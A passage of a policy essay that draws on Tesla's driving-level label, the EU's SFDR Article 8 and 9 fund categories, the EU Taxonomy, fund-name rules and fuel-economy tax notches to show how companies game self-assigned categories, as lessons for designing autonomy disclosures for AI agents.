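| What could have contradicted it? | Proof that Tesla meant the finished feature to drive unsupervised | A long unassisted run, if OpenAI had set a limit |
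| Who had that evidence? | Mostly Tesla | OpenAI and a few outside testers |
| How did officials respond? | Didn't challenge the level; acted on the advertising | No public ruling |

It helped in Tesla's case that an outside body, SAE, had written the definitions. Tesla could argue about which side of the line City Streets was on, but it couldn't declare that SAE had meant to draw the line somewhere else. OpenAI could do something close to that because it was explaining its own policy. However, SAE's definition depends on the maker's intentions, which are hard for a regulator to prove, whereas a tester could observe long-range autonomy once someone defines "long-range". A disclosure taxonomy for agents would need definitions that are written by an outside body and based on something observable.

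Where a law relies on companies' own frameworks, it could hold each company to the wording it had published before the release and interpret any ambiguity against the company, as courts often do with the party that drafted a contract. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have changed its policy, but only for later models. Companies' lawyers would respond by putting even less in the frameworks, so the law would also need to set minimum contents. An ability that nobody has properly tested should count as present, which is how OpenAI treated cybersecurity. That would sometimes burden the developer of a harmless model, but it would also give the developer a reason to build the missing test.

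Companies should also have to report the evidence needed to check their autonomy level, whichever level they claim. Under its Level 2 label, Tesla could keep its disengagement records private. For the refund agent, the equivalent evidence is the intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a person corrects, completes or stops the work. If only shops at level 4 and above had to report this rate, a shop could file at level 3 and withhold the figure that would expose a false label.

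## Categories that companies assign to themselves: the EU's Article 8 and Article 9 funds

In March 2021, thousands of European investment funds began reporting how green they were under a single set of definitions. Fund managers chose which definition applied to their own funds, much as Tesla chose its driving level. Because funds also report their holdings and the money coming in, researchers could check whether the categories had any effect. Nobody has yet been able to do this for AI agents.

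### What Articles 6, 8 and 9 required

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2088* (2019), usually called the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation or SFDR, didn't set out to grade funds. Its numbered articles list what a manager must explain to investors before they buy:

| Article | Which funds | What the manager must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All funds | How the manager takes account of environmental and social risks to the fund's value, or why they don't matter |
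| 8 | Funds that promote environmental or social characteristics and invest in well-governed companies | How the fund meets those characteristics |
| 9 | Funds that have sustainable investment as their objective | How the fund will attain that objective, or how the index it follows fits it |

An "Article 6 fund" came to mean one that fell under neither Article 8 nor Article 9. Managers chose the article because they wrote the explanations and knew best what a fund was promoting or aiming for. National regulators reviewed fund documents, but the regulation gave nobody the job of assigning the category.

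Article 8 did not require a fund to hold any minimum share of green assets. A fund could qualify by promoting a single environmental characteristic "among other characteristics". In July 2021 the European Commission published answers to questions about the regulation. The law firm Linklaters complained in *EU SFDR* that the answers gave "promotion" a very broad meaning.

Article 9 looked stricter because it depended on a definition of "sustainable investment". The investment had to contribute to an environmental or social objective, do no significant harm to any such objective, and be in a company with good governance. But the regulation didn't specify how large the contribution had to be or how much harm counted as significant. In April 2023, two years after the rules took effect, the Commission confirmed that the definition did "not prescribe any specific approach" to measuring the contribution,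 according to Mondaq's *Sustainable Finance Update*. Managers had to disclose their method, and they could apply the definition to a whole company or to one of its activities.

Suppose a fund holds shares in ten companies, each of which earns 30% of its revenue from wind power and the rest from ordinary engineering. All ten pass the tests for harm and governance. A manager who counts only the wind business reports that 30% of the fund is in sustainable investments. Another manager, who counts a whole company as sustainable if at least a quarter of its revenue is green, reports 100% for the same shares.

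### How a disclosure duty became a sales label

Investors wanted green funds and the EU had no official label for them, so managers advertised their funds by article number. In a report quoted in Pinsent Masons' *SFDR disclosure compliance risks ‘greenwashing’ by EU financial firms*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) wrote that "some managers have also used Articles 8 and 9 as proxy labels" and warned about "the misuse of SFDR as a marketing tool". In a 2024 opinion, ESMA and its sister agencies for banking and insurance, together called the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), said more bluntly that managers had used both categories "since the outset in marketing material as 'quality labels' for sustainability" (quoted in Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*).

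Another EU law made the label more useful for selling funds. From November 2022, according to Pinsent Masons, a financial adviser could treat an Article 8 or 9 fund as suitable for a client who had expressed no view on sustainability, but couldn't treat an Article 6 fund as suitable for a client who wanted sustainability. Article 8 funds therefore had more potential buyers than Article 6 funds, so managers had a reason to meet the minimum requirements for Article 8 but little reason to exceed them.

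In the second quarter of 2022 alone, 652 funds moved up from Article 6 to Article 8, according to Morningstar's *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months*. Some managers rewrote a fund's whole strategy or adopted binding environmental criteria. Others did less. For example, three broadly diversified BlackRock funds that moved up late that year had started applying the company's baseline screens for the region.

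### The downgrades of late 2022

Article 9 funds soon began moving the other way. In the summer of 2022, ESMA clarified that the Commission's answers from a year earlier meant an Article 9 fund may hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging.

Few funds had committed to anything like that. According to Morningstar figures in Sustainable Investor's *Taking a Step Down*, published that September, only 2.3% of Article 9 funds had more than 90% of their money in sustainable investments, and 40% had less than half. The article also cites the data company FE fundinfo's analysis of about 6,000 Article 9 funds and share classes. Only 79 had set their minimum share of sustainable investments at 100%, and most had left the field blank.

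From 1 January 2023, more detailed rules also required managers to describe each fund's approach in standard documents, including the minimum share of sustainable investments it would hold. Many managers reconsidered a fund's category while preparing its documents.

Bioy, Wang and Carabia (2023), in *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds*, a review for the fund-data company Morningstar, counted 307 funds that moved from Article 9 to Article 8 between the end of September and early January. These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of the money in Article 9 funds. Amundi moved 51 funds and BlackRock 16. Article 9's share of fund assets fell from 5.2% to 3.3%, while Article 8's rose from 48.3% to 52.2%. The next quarter's edition (2023) found only about a dozen more such moves.

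### Gaming, caution or an unclear rule

The downgrades may be an admission that managers had mislabeled their funds. Sustainable Investor describes an early rush into Article 9 by managers seeking to benefit from demand for green products. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scheitza, Busch and Metzler in which only 37% of Article 9 funds met the requirements for having a real impact. *Market-Implied Sustainability* (2025) reports that among funds that fell all the way from Article 9 to Article 6, 74% had followed a general environmental and social approach, while only 26% had pursued a strategy aimed at impact.

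The index funds don't fit this account. About 41% of the downgraded funds were passive, meaning they followed an index, and nearly all of these followed one of two kinds of climate benchmark defined in EU law. The stricter kind, a "Paris-aligned" benchmark, must have a carbon footprint at least 50% below that of the wider market it draws on. Both kinds must cut emissions by at least 7% a year. Article 9 names these benchmarks in its paragraph on funds that aim to reduce emissions, so a manager could reasonably have concluded that a fund following one belonged there. But the index providers hadn't designed the benchmarks to contain only "sustainable investments" as SFDR defines the term.

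In November 2022, supervisors asked the Commission whether such funds automatically qualified for Article 9. The Commission published its answers in April 2023, three months after the deadline. In the meantime, Amundi and BlackRock moved many of these funds to Article 8, while the Norwegian manager DNB left its own in Article 9 and waited. As a result, funds following the same type of index carried different labels without any of these managers lying.

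The supervisors had recognized the confusion. When the ESAs (2022) published clarifications of the detailed rules in June, they said they had received "numerous requests" for them, including from the national authorities responsible for enforcing the rules. Hugo Gallagher of Eurosif, which represents the sustainable-finance industry, told Sustainable Investor that managers had been "left to their own devices when it comes to interpreting" Article 9. He added that many managers acting in good faith worried that their clients would define sustainable investment differently.

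What the funds did next suggests caution. Allcott and colleagues found that downgraded funds barely changed their holdings, so most managers were probably not abandoning a green strategy. They had the same portfolio as before and a label that had become riskier to use. (A manager who had exaggerated from the start might also correct the label and leave the portfolio alone, so this doesn't clear anyone.)

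If the downgrades were a clean-up of false labels, the funds that remained in Article 9 are harder to explain. After the downgrades, only 6.3% of Article 9 funds targeted 90% to 100% sustainable investments, and only 36 funds in the sample of Bioy and colleagues targeted 100%. Funds may have held more sustainable investments than they targeted, but if a target below 100% made the label false, almost the whole category was still mislabeled.

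An unclear rule seems to explain most of the episode, and caution explains its timing. Some managers probably chose Article 9 because it helped sell their funds, but supervisors couldn't identify them without a common method of counting sustainable investments. The managers corrected their labels once they knew what figure the label implied and had to print their own figure next to it. A form for AI agents could apply the same pressure by requiring companies to state, next to the autonomy level, the share of the agent's actions that a person examined.

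### Whether the labels attracted money

The gain from mislabeling a fund depends on whether investors respond to the label. Allcott and colleagues studied 20,501 funds sold in Europe outside the UK, using monthly data from February 2019 to December 2023. Their introduction puts the split in March 2021 at about 7% Article 9, 57% Article 8 and 35% Article 6, while their data section gives 5%, 50% and 45%. On either count, at least half the funds started in Article 8. (Bioy and colleagues' figure for January 2023 was only 34.6% of funds, probably because they counted funds with no stated article as Article 6, while Allcott and colleagues dropped funds with no classification.)

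They measured each fund's flow, which is the money investors added or withdrew as a share of its assets. If a fund starts the month with €100 million, earns 2% and ends with €105 million, investors must have added 105 − 102 = €3 million, a flow of 3%.

Allcott and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If flows into Article 9 funds rose from 1% to 1.5% a month while flows into Article 6 funds rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, the estimated effect of the label would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 percentage points. They compared the nine months before SFDR took effect with the nine months after, using 13,582 funds with complete records, and adjusted for differences such as past returns and fund type.

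They found no statistically significant effect. Relative to Article 6 funds, monthly flows rose by 0.04 percentage points for Article 8 funds and fell by 0.06 points for Article 9 funds. The Article 9 estimate is less precise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.28 points. These funds' average inflow was 1.27% a month, so the label could have raised inflows by as much as a fifth without the study detecting it.

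The adjustments could also have hidden an effect. One of them removes shifts in demand for funds with a sustainability mandate, and 86% of Article 9 funds already had such a mandate before SFDR. But Allcott and colleagues report that this adjustment made little difference to their main conclusions.

Allcott and colleagues also compared funds that changed category once with funds that never did, and again found no significant response from investors to either upgrades or downgrades. They suggest this may be why so many managers gave up the Article 9 label, since it carried legal risk and brought in little money.

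Allcott and colleagues list five earlier studies that found higher inflows into funds with greener labels, and they can explain one of these results fairly well. Emiris, Harris and Koulischer (2023) looked mostly at the period just after March 2021 and found more money going into Article 8 and 9 funds than into Article 6 funds. Allcott and colleagues found the same gap, but it predated the labels. Their disagreement with Becker, Martin and Walter (2022) and with Ferriani (2023) is harder to explain, because those studies used a broadly similar method over a slightly shorter period. The choice of funds may matter, since Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Article 8 rose to 0.21 percentage points a month, on the edge of statistical significance, when they looked only at funds that invest in shares.

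### Why investors didn't respond

Investors seemed to care about sustainability, since money had been flowing fastest into the funds that would later become Article 9. The labels mostly repeated what investors could already learn from fund names, mandates and commercial ratings. Only 0.3% of future Article 6 funds had a sustainability mandate, compared with 86% of future Article 9 funds.

Many investors also didn't understand the labels. In July 2024, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,465 investors in 11 EU countries. Only 23.5% had heard of SFDR, and only 42.3% of those knew that Article 9 was the greenest category.

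The same people then took part in an experiment. Each divided €1,000 among four funds, two from Article 6 and one each from Articles 8 and 9, knowing only basic facts such as fees and past returns. Each then divided another €1,000 among four different funds, this time with some information about sustainability. To encourage serious answers, the researchers promised to carry out one choice for each of two randomly selected participants. The information had these effects, in percentage points:

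| Information added | Share put into Article 9 | Share put into Articles 8 and 9 together |
|---|---|---|
| Article labels in the industry's usual format | +1.3 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Morningstar's one-to-five "globe" rating | +2.8 | +6.6 |
| Article labels with plain definitions and colors | +10.1 | +11.4 |

The plain version explained the categories in simple terms, used much less text, and marked the funds orange, yellow or green, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the definitions. The participants were also young (33 on average) and mostly well educated, and they chose among four funds, not thousands. Still, the usual format had almost no effect on the same kind of people. *The Limited Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, a summary by Smeets, one of the paper's four authors, concludes that disclosure can work when investors can easily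 understand and use it.

Clearer labels also make mislabeling more profitable, because investors pay a premium only for differences they can see. Regulators should therefore have their checks ready before they clarify the labels.

The lack of new information may be less of a problem for agents. Fund investors could consult ratings and published holdings, but Staufer and colleagues found that companies publish little about the safety of their agents. An autonomy level would often tell readers something they couldn't find elsewhere, making it more useful but also more tempting to falsify.

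### Whether the funds became greener

SFDR might still have worked if it had led managers to buy different assets, but Allcott and colleagues found only small changes. Carbon emissions from Article 8 portfolios fell by about 8% relative to Article 6 portfolios after the EU announced and then introduced the regulation, but the decline seems to have started before the announcement. Emissions from Article 9 portfolios didn't change, though their environmental scores improved slightly. After a downgrade, portfolio emissions rose by about 6%. This increase was statistically significant overall but not in the month-by-month estimate, and it was small compared with the usual differences between funds.

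Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2024), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about Article 9. They built a "Greenwashing Index" for funds that invest in shares. For each quarter, they measured the net reduction in the carbon intensity of a fund's portfolio that resulted from its trades. They then calculated how much of the money flowing into the fund was not matched by such reductions, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100, where a high score means that the fund attracted a lot of money but did little to reduce its portfolio's carbon intensity.

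After SFDR took effect, the index fell for Article 9 funds compared with Article 6 and unclassified funds, but the fall for Article 8 funds was not significant. Article 9 managers mainly shifted money towards companies with lower emissions, and also sold some high emitters. Abouarab and colleagues found no such improvement when they ran the same test on earlier years, which makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation.

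Several differences could account for the two results on Article 9:

| | Allcott and colleagues | Abouarab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | All types, with separate results for share funds | Share funds |
| Comparison group | Article 6 | Article 6 and unclassified |
| What they measured | Flows, and the greenness of the whole portfolio | Inflows not matched by carbon-cutting trades |
| Article 8 | Small fall in emissions, probably an older trend | No significant improvement |
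| Article 9 | No change in emissions | Less greenwashing |

The type of fund can't be the whole explanation, because Allcott and colleagues found no significant change in Article 9 emissions among share funds either. The difference between the measures probably matters more. The Greenwashing Index can fall because a fund cuts more carbon or because it takes in less money, while a portfolio's emissions depend only on what it holds. The evidence on trades suggests that some of the improvement was real, but it may have been too small to show up in the whole portfolio.

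The index is also a poor measure for funds that were green to begin with. A fund that holds only wind farms has no polluters to sell, so new money would push up its score even though the fund is keeping its promise. The same would happen to a fund with a social objective such as affordable housing. Allcott and colleagues' broader measures seem a better guide to whether SFDR changed what investors owned. In Article 8 funds, which held most of the money, neither study found a substantial improvement attributable to the regulation.

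### A middle category with no minimum

Funds entered Article 8 from both sides. EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, used Morningstar's counts to explain the category's growth in the second half of 2022:

| Where the Article 8 funds came from | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up from Article 6 | 315 | 85 |
| Moved down from Article 9 | 41 | 307 |
| Newly launched | 137 | 165 |

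Funds continued to upgrade after the Article 9 wave ended, and more than 260 moved from Article 6 to Article 8 in the following quarter. By September 2024, Article 8 and 9 funds together held more than €6 trillion, according to figures cited in *Market-Implied Sustainability*.

To use invented figures, suppose a manager expects to earn an extra €3 million in fees by moving a fund from Article 6 to Article 8, and another €1 million by moving it to Article 9. The paperwork for Article 8 costs €500,000, and Article 9 adds €2 million in paperwork and legal risk. The manager would gain €2.5 million in Article 8 but only €1.5 million in Article 9. The fund's holdings don't affect this calculation, because almost any fund qualifies for Article 8. A fund that excludes a few industries is in the same category as one that, in Hugo Gallagher's words, is "very ambitious".

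An autonomy scale could easily acquire a category like this. If level 3 meant "acts with human oversight" and audits began at level 4, a shop whose clerks check every refund and a shop whose manager skims a weekly summary could both file at level 3. Investors would take the label to mean that the agent does real work, regulators would take it to mean that people supervise the agent, and neither shop would have made a false statement. To prevent this, level 3 would need a minimum level of oversight, such as a person examining each payment before it goes out, and any agent below that minimum would have to move up to level 4.

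A required figure can also help investors distinguish between products in the same category. In the third quarter of 2023, investors withdrew €20.5 billion from Article 8 funds, and that quarter's edition of *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* found that the withdrawals came disproportionately from funds with no commitment to sustainable investments. Investors may have left those funds for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that some learned more from a fund's stated minimum of sustainable investments than from its article number. The EU is now negotiating a replacement for the categories, as set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

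## Numeric thresholds and activity criteria: what happens when the definition is strict

On 19 November 2026, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to replace Articles 8 and 9 with categories that set a minimum share of qualifying investments. The EU Taxonomy already sets thresholds for individual economic activities, and funds with "sustainable" in their names already have to meet quotas for their holdings. Strict definitions give companies less room to interpret the rules in their favor, but companies can still lobby for a different number, change what goes into the calculation, stop using the regulated word, or improve a product just enough to pass.

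### How the EU Taxonomy classifies an activity

The EU Taxonomy, created by a 2020 regulation, lists economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable and gives technical criteria for each. It grades activities, so one company can have both green and ordinary revenue. For an invented car-leasing company with €100 million in revenue in 2025, the steps work like this:

1. **Eligible activity.** Leasing cars is on the list and brings in €90 million. The company's roadside cafés bring in the other €10 million and aren't on the list.
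2. **Substantial contribution.** The activity must contribute to at least one of six environmental goals. For leased cars, the climate criterion was an official rating below 50 grams of CO2 per kilometer until the end of 2025, and has been zero since. Electric cars (€20 million) and plug-in hybrids rated at 40 grams (€10 million) pass in 2025. Petrol cars (€60 million) fail.
3. **No significant harm.** The activity mustn't seriously damage the other five goals. Among other things, a car's tires must be in the better classes for noise and rolling resistance. Suppose electric cars worth €5 million in revenue have the wrong tires, which leaves €25 million.
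4. **Minimum safeguards.** The company must follow international standards on matters such as human rights and bribery. If it doesn't, none of its revenue counts.
5. **Aligned share.** The company divides €25 million by its total revenue and reports 25%. It makes similar calculations for its investment and running costs.

In 2026 the hybrids no longer qualify, so the share drops to 15% even though the fleet is the same. The fund manager who could report either 30% or 100% for the same ten companies had far more freedom than this definition allows.

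The result still depends on how emissions are measured. In 2024 the European Commission published data from cars' fuel meters showing that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official ratings on the road. A hybrid rated at 40 grams might emit 140. The leasing company would have reported accurately and met a strict limit, yet €10 million of its "green" revenue would have come from cars well above that limit. A numeric limit on an agent's autonomy would have the same weakness if the company tested the agent under conditions unlike those in which customers use it.

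### A second set of numbers for gas

The Taxonomy limits several ways of generating electricity to 100 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the life cycle. Gas plants generally can't meet this limit without capturing their emissions. In 2022 the Commission added an alternative for gas plants that receive a construction permit by the end of 2030. Such a plant can qualify with direct emissions below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or with emissions that average no more than 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years.

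The second option lets in plants that exceed 270 grams. A modern gas plant emits roughly 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, so it reaches 550 kilograms after running for about 1,570 hours, or 18% of the year. It can stay within that limit by running only when demand is high. To qualify, it must also replace a dirtier plant and switch to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035, among other conditions. The same act admitted nuclear plants under separate criteria.

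The Commission's expert advisers objected to the act, but in July 2022 the European Parliament voted 328 to 278 against blocking it. Austria sued to annul the act. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, holding that the Commission was entitled to find that nuclear power and gas could contribute substantially to climate goals under certain conditions.

No gas company could have made this change by itself, whereas a manager who wanted a looser reading of "sustainable investment" under SFDR could adopt one. To change the Taxonomy, supporters of gas had to win a public argument, and the outcome applied to every company. A fixed autonomy scale would probably attract similar lobbying, for example to exempt customer-service agents from a limit on unapproved payments. Such an exemption would weaken the scale, but readers could at least see it in the law.

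### What goes into the denominator

Banks report a green asset ratio, the share of their covered assets that finances Taxonomy-aligned activities. Under the original rules, loans to most small companies counted toward the total but couldn't count as green, because those companies didn't have to publish Taxonomy figures.

Suppose a bank has lent €60 million to large companies and €40 million to small ones, and €6 million of the loans to large companies are aligned. Its ratio is 6%, even if the small companies spend their entire €40 million on solar panels. Banks complained that this made lenders to small businesses look less green than they were.

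In July 2025 the Commission adopted changes that removed companies outside the EU's mandatory sustainability reporting from the denominator. The example bank's ratio rises to 6 ÷ 60 = 10% with no new green loans. The new figure is a fairer measure of the loans the bank can assess, but it excludes the other 40%. Anyone comparing ratios from before and after the change could mistake the increase for progress.

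The same package let companies skip the assessment of activities that together make up less than 10% of the relevant total, such as revenue. A separate law, agreed in December 2025 and adopted in 2026, limited mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in revenue, so fewer companies have to apply the criteria even if the criteria stay strict.

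The choice of denominator would matter just as much for agents. Suppose the refund agent looks up 9,800 orders and issues 200 refunds in a month, and a clerk examines 100 of the refunds and nothing else. The clerk has examined 1% of the agent's actions and 50% of its payments. A form that asked for "the share of actions examined" without defining an action would let the shop report either figure. The form should ask about payments separately, and it shouldn't exempt small shares of activity, because refunds are only 2% of this agent's actions.

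### Rules for words in fund names

A fund's name reaches many investors who never read its disclosures. Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), writing for ESMA, counted 1,834 EU funds that added a term related to ESG (environmental, social and governance matters) to their names between 2018 and 2024. Slides from ESMA (2026) put the reward at 9% more inflows, or 16% for environmental terms. Allcott and colleagues found no significant response to the article labels, so the words in a name may be more valuable to managers than the legal category. (Funds may also advertise more when they change their names, which would exaggerate the effect.)

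In May 2024 ESMA published guidelines on these words. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply. ESMA (2025) summarizes the criteria in three groups:

| Words in the name | Minimum share of investments | Companies the fund must exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Transition, social or governance terms | 80% used to meet the fund's environmental or social characteristics, or its sustainable objective | Those involved in controversial weapons or tobacco, or in breach of UN or OECD standards |
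| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" itself | The same 80% | The same, plus companies above the fossil-fuel limits |
| Sustainability terms | The same 80%, and at least 50% in sustainable investments | The same as for environmental terms |

The 80% threshold is less strict than it looks because a fund largely chooses the characteristics that its investments have to meet. The 50% threshold relies on SFDR's definition of a sustainable investment, which let the manager choose the method. For the ten companies that each earn 30% of their revenue from wind power, a manager who counts only the wind business gets 30% and fails the 50% test, while one who counts whole companies gets 100% and passes.

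The fossil-fuel limits leave less discretion. A fund must exclude companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas. It must also exclude those that earn at least half from electricity generated at more than 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. A fund with "sustainable" in its name therefore could not hold a utility whose only business was gas plants emitting 260 grams, even if the plants were aligned with the Taxonomy, another EU rule with its own numeric limit.

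Even here managers have some discretion, because ESMA doesn't publish a list of excluded companies. Each manager compiles its own list or buys one from a data provider, and ESMA notes that the excluded companies may therefore differ from fund to fund.

The US has an older version of the 80% test. The SEC's Names Rule requires a fund whose name suggests a type of investment, such as "bond", to keep at least 80% of its assets in that type. In September 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, such as "growth" or "ESG". Funds must check their holdings at least quarterly, and if they fall below 80%, they generally have 90 days to return to it. In March 2025 the SEC postponed compliance with the extended rule to 11 June 2026 for fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets and to 11 December 2026 for smaller ones.

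The SEC doesn't require green funds to exclude fossil fuels. A fund can define the terms in its own name, as long as the definition is reasonable and fits plain English or established industry use. One "green" fund could therefore hold an oil company that it considers a leader in cutting emissions, while another excludes the whole industry, and both could report that 80% of their assets fit their names.

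### Whether funds changed their names or their holdings

To find out how managers responded, ESMA collected notices to shareholders from the 25 largest EU managers. The notices covered 924 funds with €840 billion in assets. Of these, 600 changed their names and 530 changed their investment policies. A third of the renamed funds also changed their policies, so about 400 changed only their names.

Most of the renamed funds chose names with weaker ESG claims. Of these funds, 61% dropped every ESG term and another 21% moved to a term with easier criteria, for example from "Sustainable" to "ESG". Almost half of those that dropped every term used "Scored", "Screened", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed" instead. None of these words triggers the criteria, though an investor could easily take "Screened" to mean that the manager has removed harmful companies. ESMA says such words could be a problem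 if managers intend them to signal ESG features, and plans to monitor them. It also cites a report in whose title the German campaign group Finanzwende accuses 674 funds of evading climate rules by changing their names.

That accusation is too broad if it covers every renamed fund. A fund that holds oil companies and stops calling itself sustainable has corrected a misleading name, which is what the guidelines were for. The harder cases are funds that kept their holdings and replaced "sustainable" with another word chosen to suggest the same thing.

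About two thirds of the funds in ESMA's sample changed their names, but the share across the whole market was lower, because the sample contains only funds that had announced a response. Morningstar Sustainalytics (2025) estimated that at least 880 of the 4,570 funds covered, or 19%, had changed their names in the year to mid-May 2025. Of these, 508 dropped ESG terms, 304 swapped one for another and 68 added one. ESMA cites a later Morningstar estimate that 1,450 funds, about 30% of those covered, had changed their names since January 2024.

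The policy changes are harder to interpret. In most cases (475 funds), the fund added an explicit reference to exclusions, but some managers may already have been avoiding the companies those exclusions cover. Holdings are better evidence. ESMA examined the portfolios of 4,000 funds with ESG terms in their names and found that those with more fossil-fuel investments were more likely to drop the terms. The funds that kept the terms reduced their fossil-fuel share more than all other funds did.

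ESMA was evaluating its own rule, and its comparison can't rule out that the funds that kept their names were already selling fossil-fuel holdings. Still, this is a better result than SFDR achieved. Funds with the wrong holdings tended to leave the category, and those that stayed became somewhat greener. When funds were downgraded from Article 9 under SFDR, their portfolios barely changed.

If a rule for agents applied only to products advertised as "agents", companies could escape it in the same way, by renaming their products. A company could call its refund agent a "workflow assistant" and avoid reporting it. The duty to report should depend on what the system does, such as choosing its own steps or making payments. A separate rule could limit the use of words like "autonomous" in advertising.

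### SFDR 2.0 and its 70% threshold

The deal of 19 November revises SFDR along similar lines. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) confirmed the deal the next day. The Commission had proposed the revision, often called SFDR 2.0, in November 2025. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 24 June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), and Parliament's economic committee voted on its own position in September.

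Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) names the three new categories as sustainable, transition and ESG basics. The transition category is for investments in companies or projects that aren't yet sustainable but are on a credible path to becoming so. ESG basics is for products that consider ESG criteria but don't meet the conditions for the other two.

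Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* describes the terms of an EU deal to simplify sustainability rules for financial products. At least 70% of a product's investments must follow the strategy of its category, and the product must exclude harmful industries and activities. Only products in one of the categories may make ESG claims in their names or marketing. Alternative investment funds sold only to professional investors can choose whether to take part. The Council and Parliament still have to approve the deal formally, and the rules will apply two years after publication, so funds won't have to follow them before the end of 2028.

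The proposal fixes the worst fault of Article 8, which had no minimum. It also makes renaming less useful, although supervisors will have to decide whether "Screened" is an ESG claim. But the new minimum is lower than the 80% in ESMA's name guidelines, and the pensions magazine IPE warned that the proposal would create a second set of thresholds alongside them.

The most disputed number is in the transition category. Under the deal, a fund may count a fossil-fuel company as a transition investment if the company has a dated plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement and puts 20% of its capital spending into Taxonomy-aligned activities. That share must grow over time. An oil company that invests €2 billion in wind farms and €8 billion in new oil fields would meet the 20% test.

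Parliament's committee had proposed also requiring a company to invest more in aligned activities than in fossil-fuel expansion, a condition this oil company would have failed. Eurosif (2026) welcomed that safeguard in September but thought the whole test was too complex and might still not show that a company was changing. It wanted eligibility to depend on the company's overall strategy and spending. It also criticized both negotiating positions for leaving the "no significant harm" principle out of the sustainable category.

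Eurosif's alternative would catch more companies with one green project, but assessing "overall strategy" would require the same kind of judgment that made Article 9 so hard to apply. The committee's comparison of two spending figures seems better, because it addresses the actual worry and an auditor could still check it.

### Cars built to clear a cutoff

The best evidence on how companies behave around a cutoff comes from fuel economy. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, introduced in 1980, rises in steps as a car's miles per gallon (mpg) fall. A car rated at 14.5 mpg owes $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. Economists call such a jump a notch. In *Car Notches*, a working paper that the *Journal of Public Economics* published in revised form in 2012, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) examined whether carmakers engineered their cars to land just above the notches.

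Since 1991, every step in the tax has fallen between a rating ending in .4 and one ending in .5. Without the tax, the two endings should be about equally common, but Sallee and Slemrod found 99 taxed models ending in .4 and 150 ending in .5. If the endings were equally likely, an imbalance that large would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Models that sold more were more likely to be on the lower-tax side, as expected if redesigning a model has a fixed cost.

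Pickup trucks, vans and sport-utility vehicles are exempt from the tax, and so are cars that are efficient enough. Neither group showed bunching at .5, so the bunching among cars subject to the tax is unlikely to be an accident of engineering or of the test.

Bunching was strongest at 22.5 mpg, where the tax stops altogether. Sallee and Slemrod fitted a smooth curve to the ratings of cars further from this cutoff and used it to predict how ratings would be distributed near it. The curve predicted that 57% of the cars within 1 mpg of the cutoff would be above it, but 82% were. About 25 in every 100 cars in that range were therefore untaxed when the trend suggested they would be taxed. Carmakers may have wanted to avoid the name "gas guzzler" as well as the $1,000 tax.

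Canada provided a test of how fast companies react. In March 2007, its government announced new rebates and taxes that changed at set fuel-economy cutoffs, apparently surprising the industry. Carmakers had already designed their 2007 models but could still adjust their 2008 models. Among models that started within 0.3 liters per 100 kilometers of a better bracket and whose fuel economy then changed, 26 finished at or just past the cutoff and three finished just short of it. Models that close to a cutoff were about twice as likely as others to improve by at least 0.3 liters per 100 kilometers (28% against 14%).

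### Small improvements and false ones

Most of these carmakers hadn't faked anything. They could make a car burn slightly less fuel by reducing its weight, using thinner lubricants or adding a spoiler. Some changes had more to do with the test than with ordinary driving. Many people believe that, to reduce the tax, carmakers fitted certain manual cars with a "skip shift", which forces the driver from first gear into fourth at some speeds. Owners can buy kits advertised as disabling it. An approval step that customers can switch off after the company has filed its autonomy level would work similarly.

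Other companies moved their products into a different category. As the tax on cars tightened in the 1980s, the share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 mpg fell sharply and the share of exempt light trucks in that range rose. In earlier work, Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. Sallee and Slemrod also report that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with windows in place of panels and upholstered seats in the back.

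A notch also leads companies to improve the wrong products. The Gas Guzzler Tax falls by an average of about $800 for each extra mpg. If the notches are 1 mpg apart, a carmaker that raises a rating from 14.4 to 14.5 saves $800 for 0.1 mpg, or $8,000 per mpg. Raising it from 14.5 to 15.4 saves nothing. Assuming each extra mpg is worth $800 to society, Sallee and Slemrod estimate that these last-minute adjustments cost society a net $10.50 for each car in the taxed range, while a tax that rose smoothly would have produced a gain of $2.70 per car.

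Companies can game notches even when no tax is involved. US fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so a highway rating of 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 appears as 30. Among 1,424 cars next to a rounding point, 791 were on the better side, compared with an expected 712. The effect was larger for city ratings. A company that reports an autonomy level to investors would have a similar reason to get just over the threshold for the next level, even if no legal duty depended on it.

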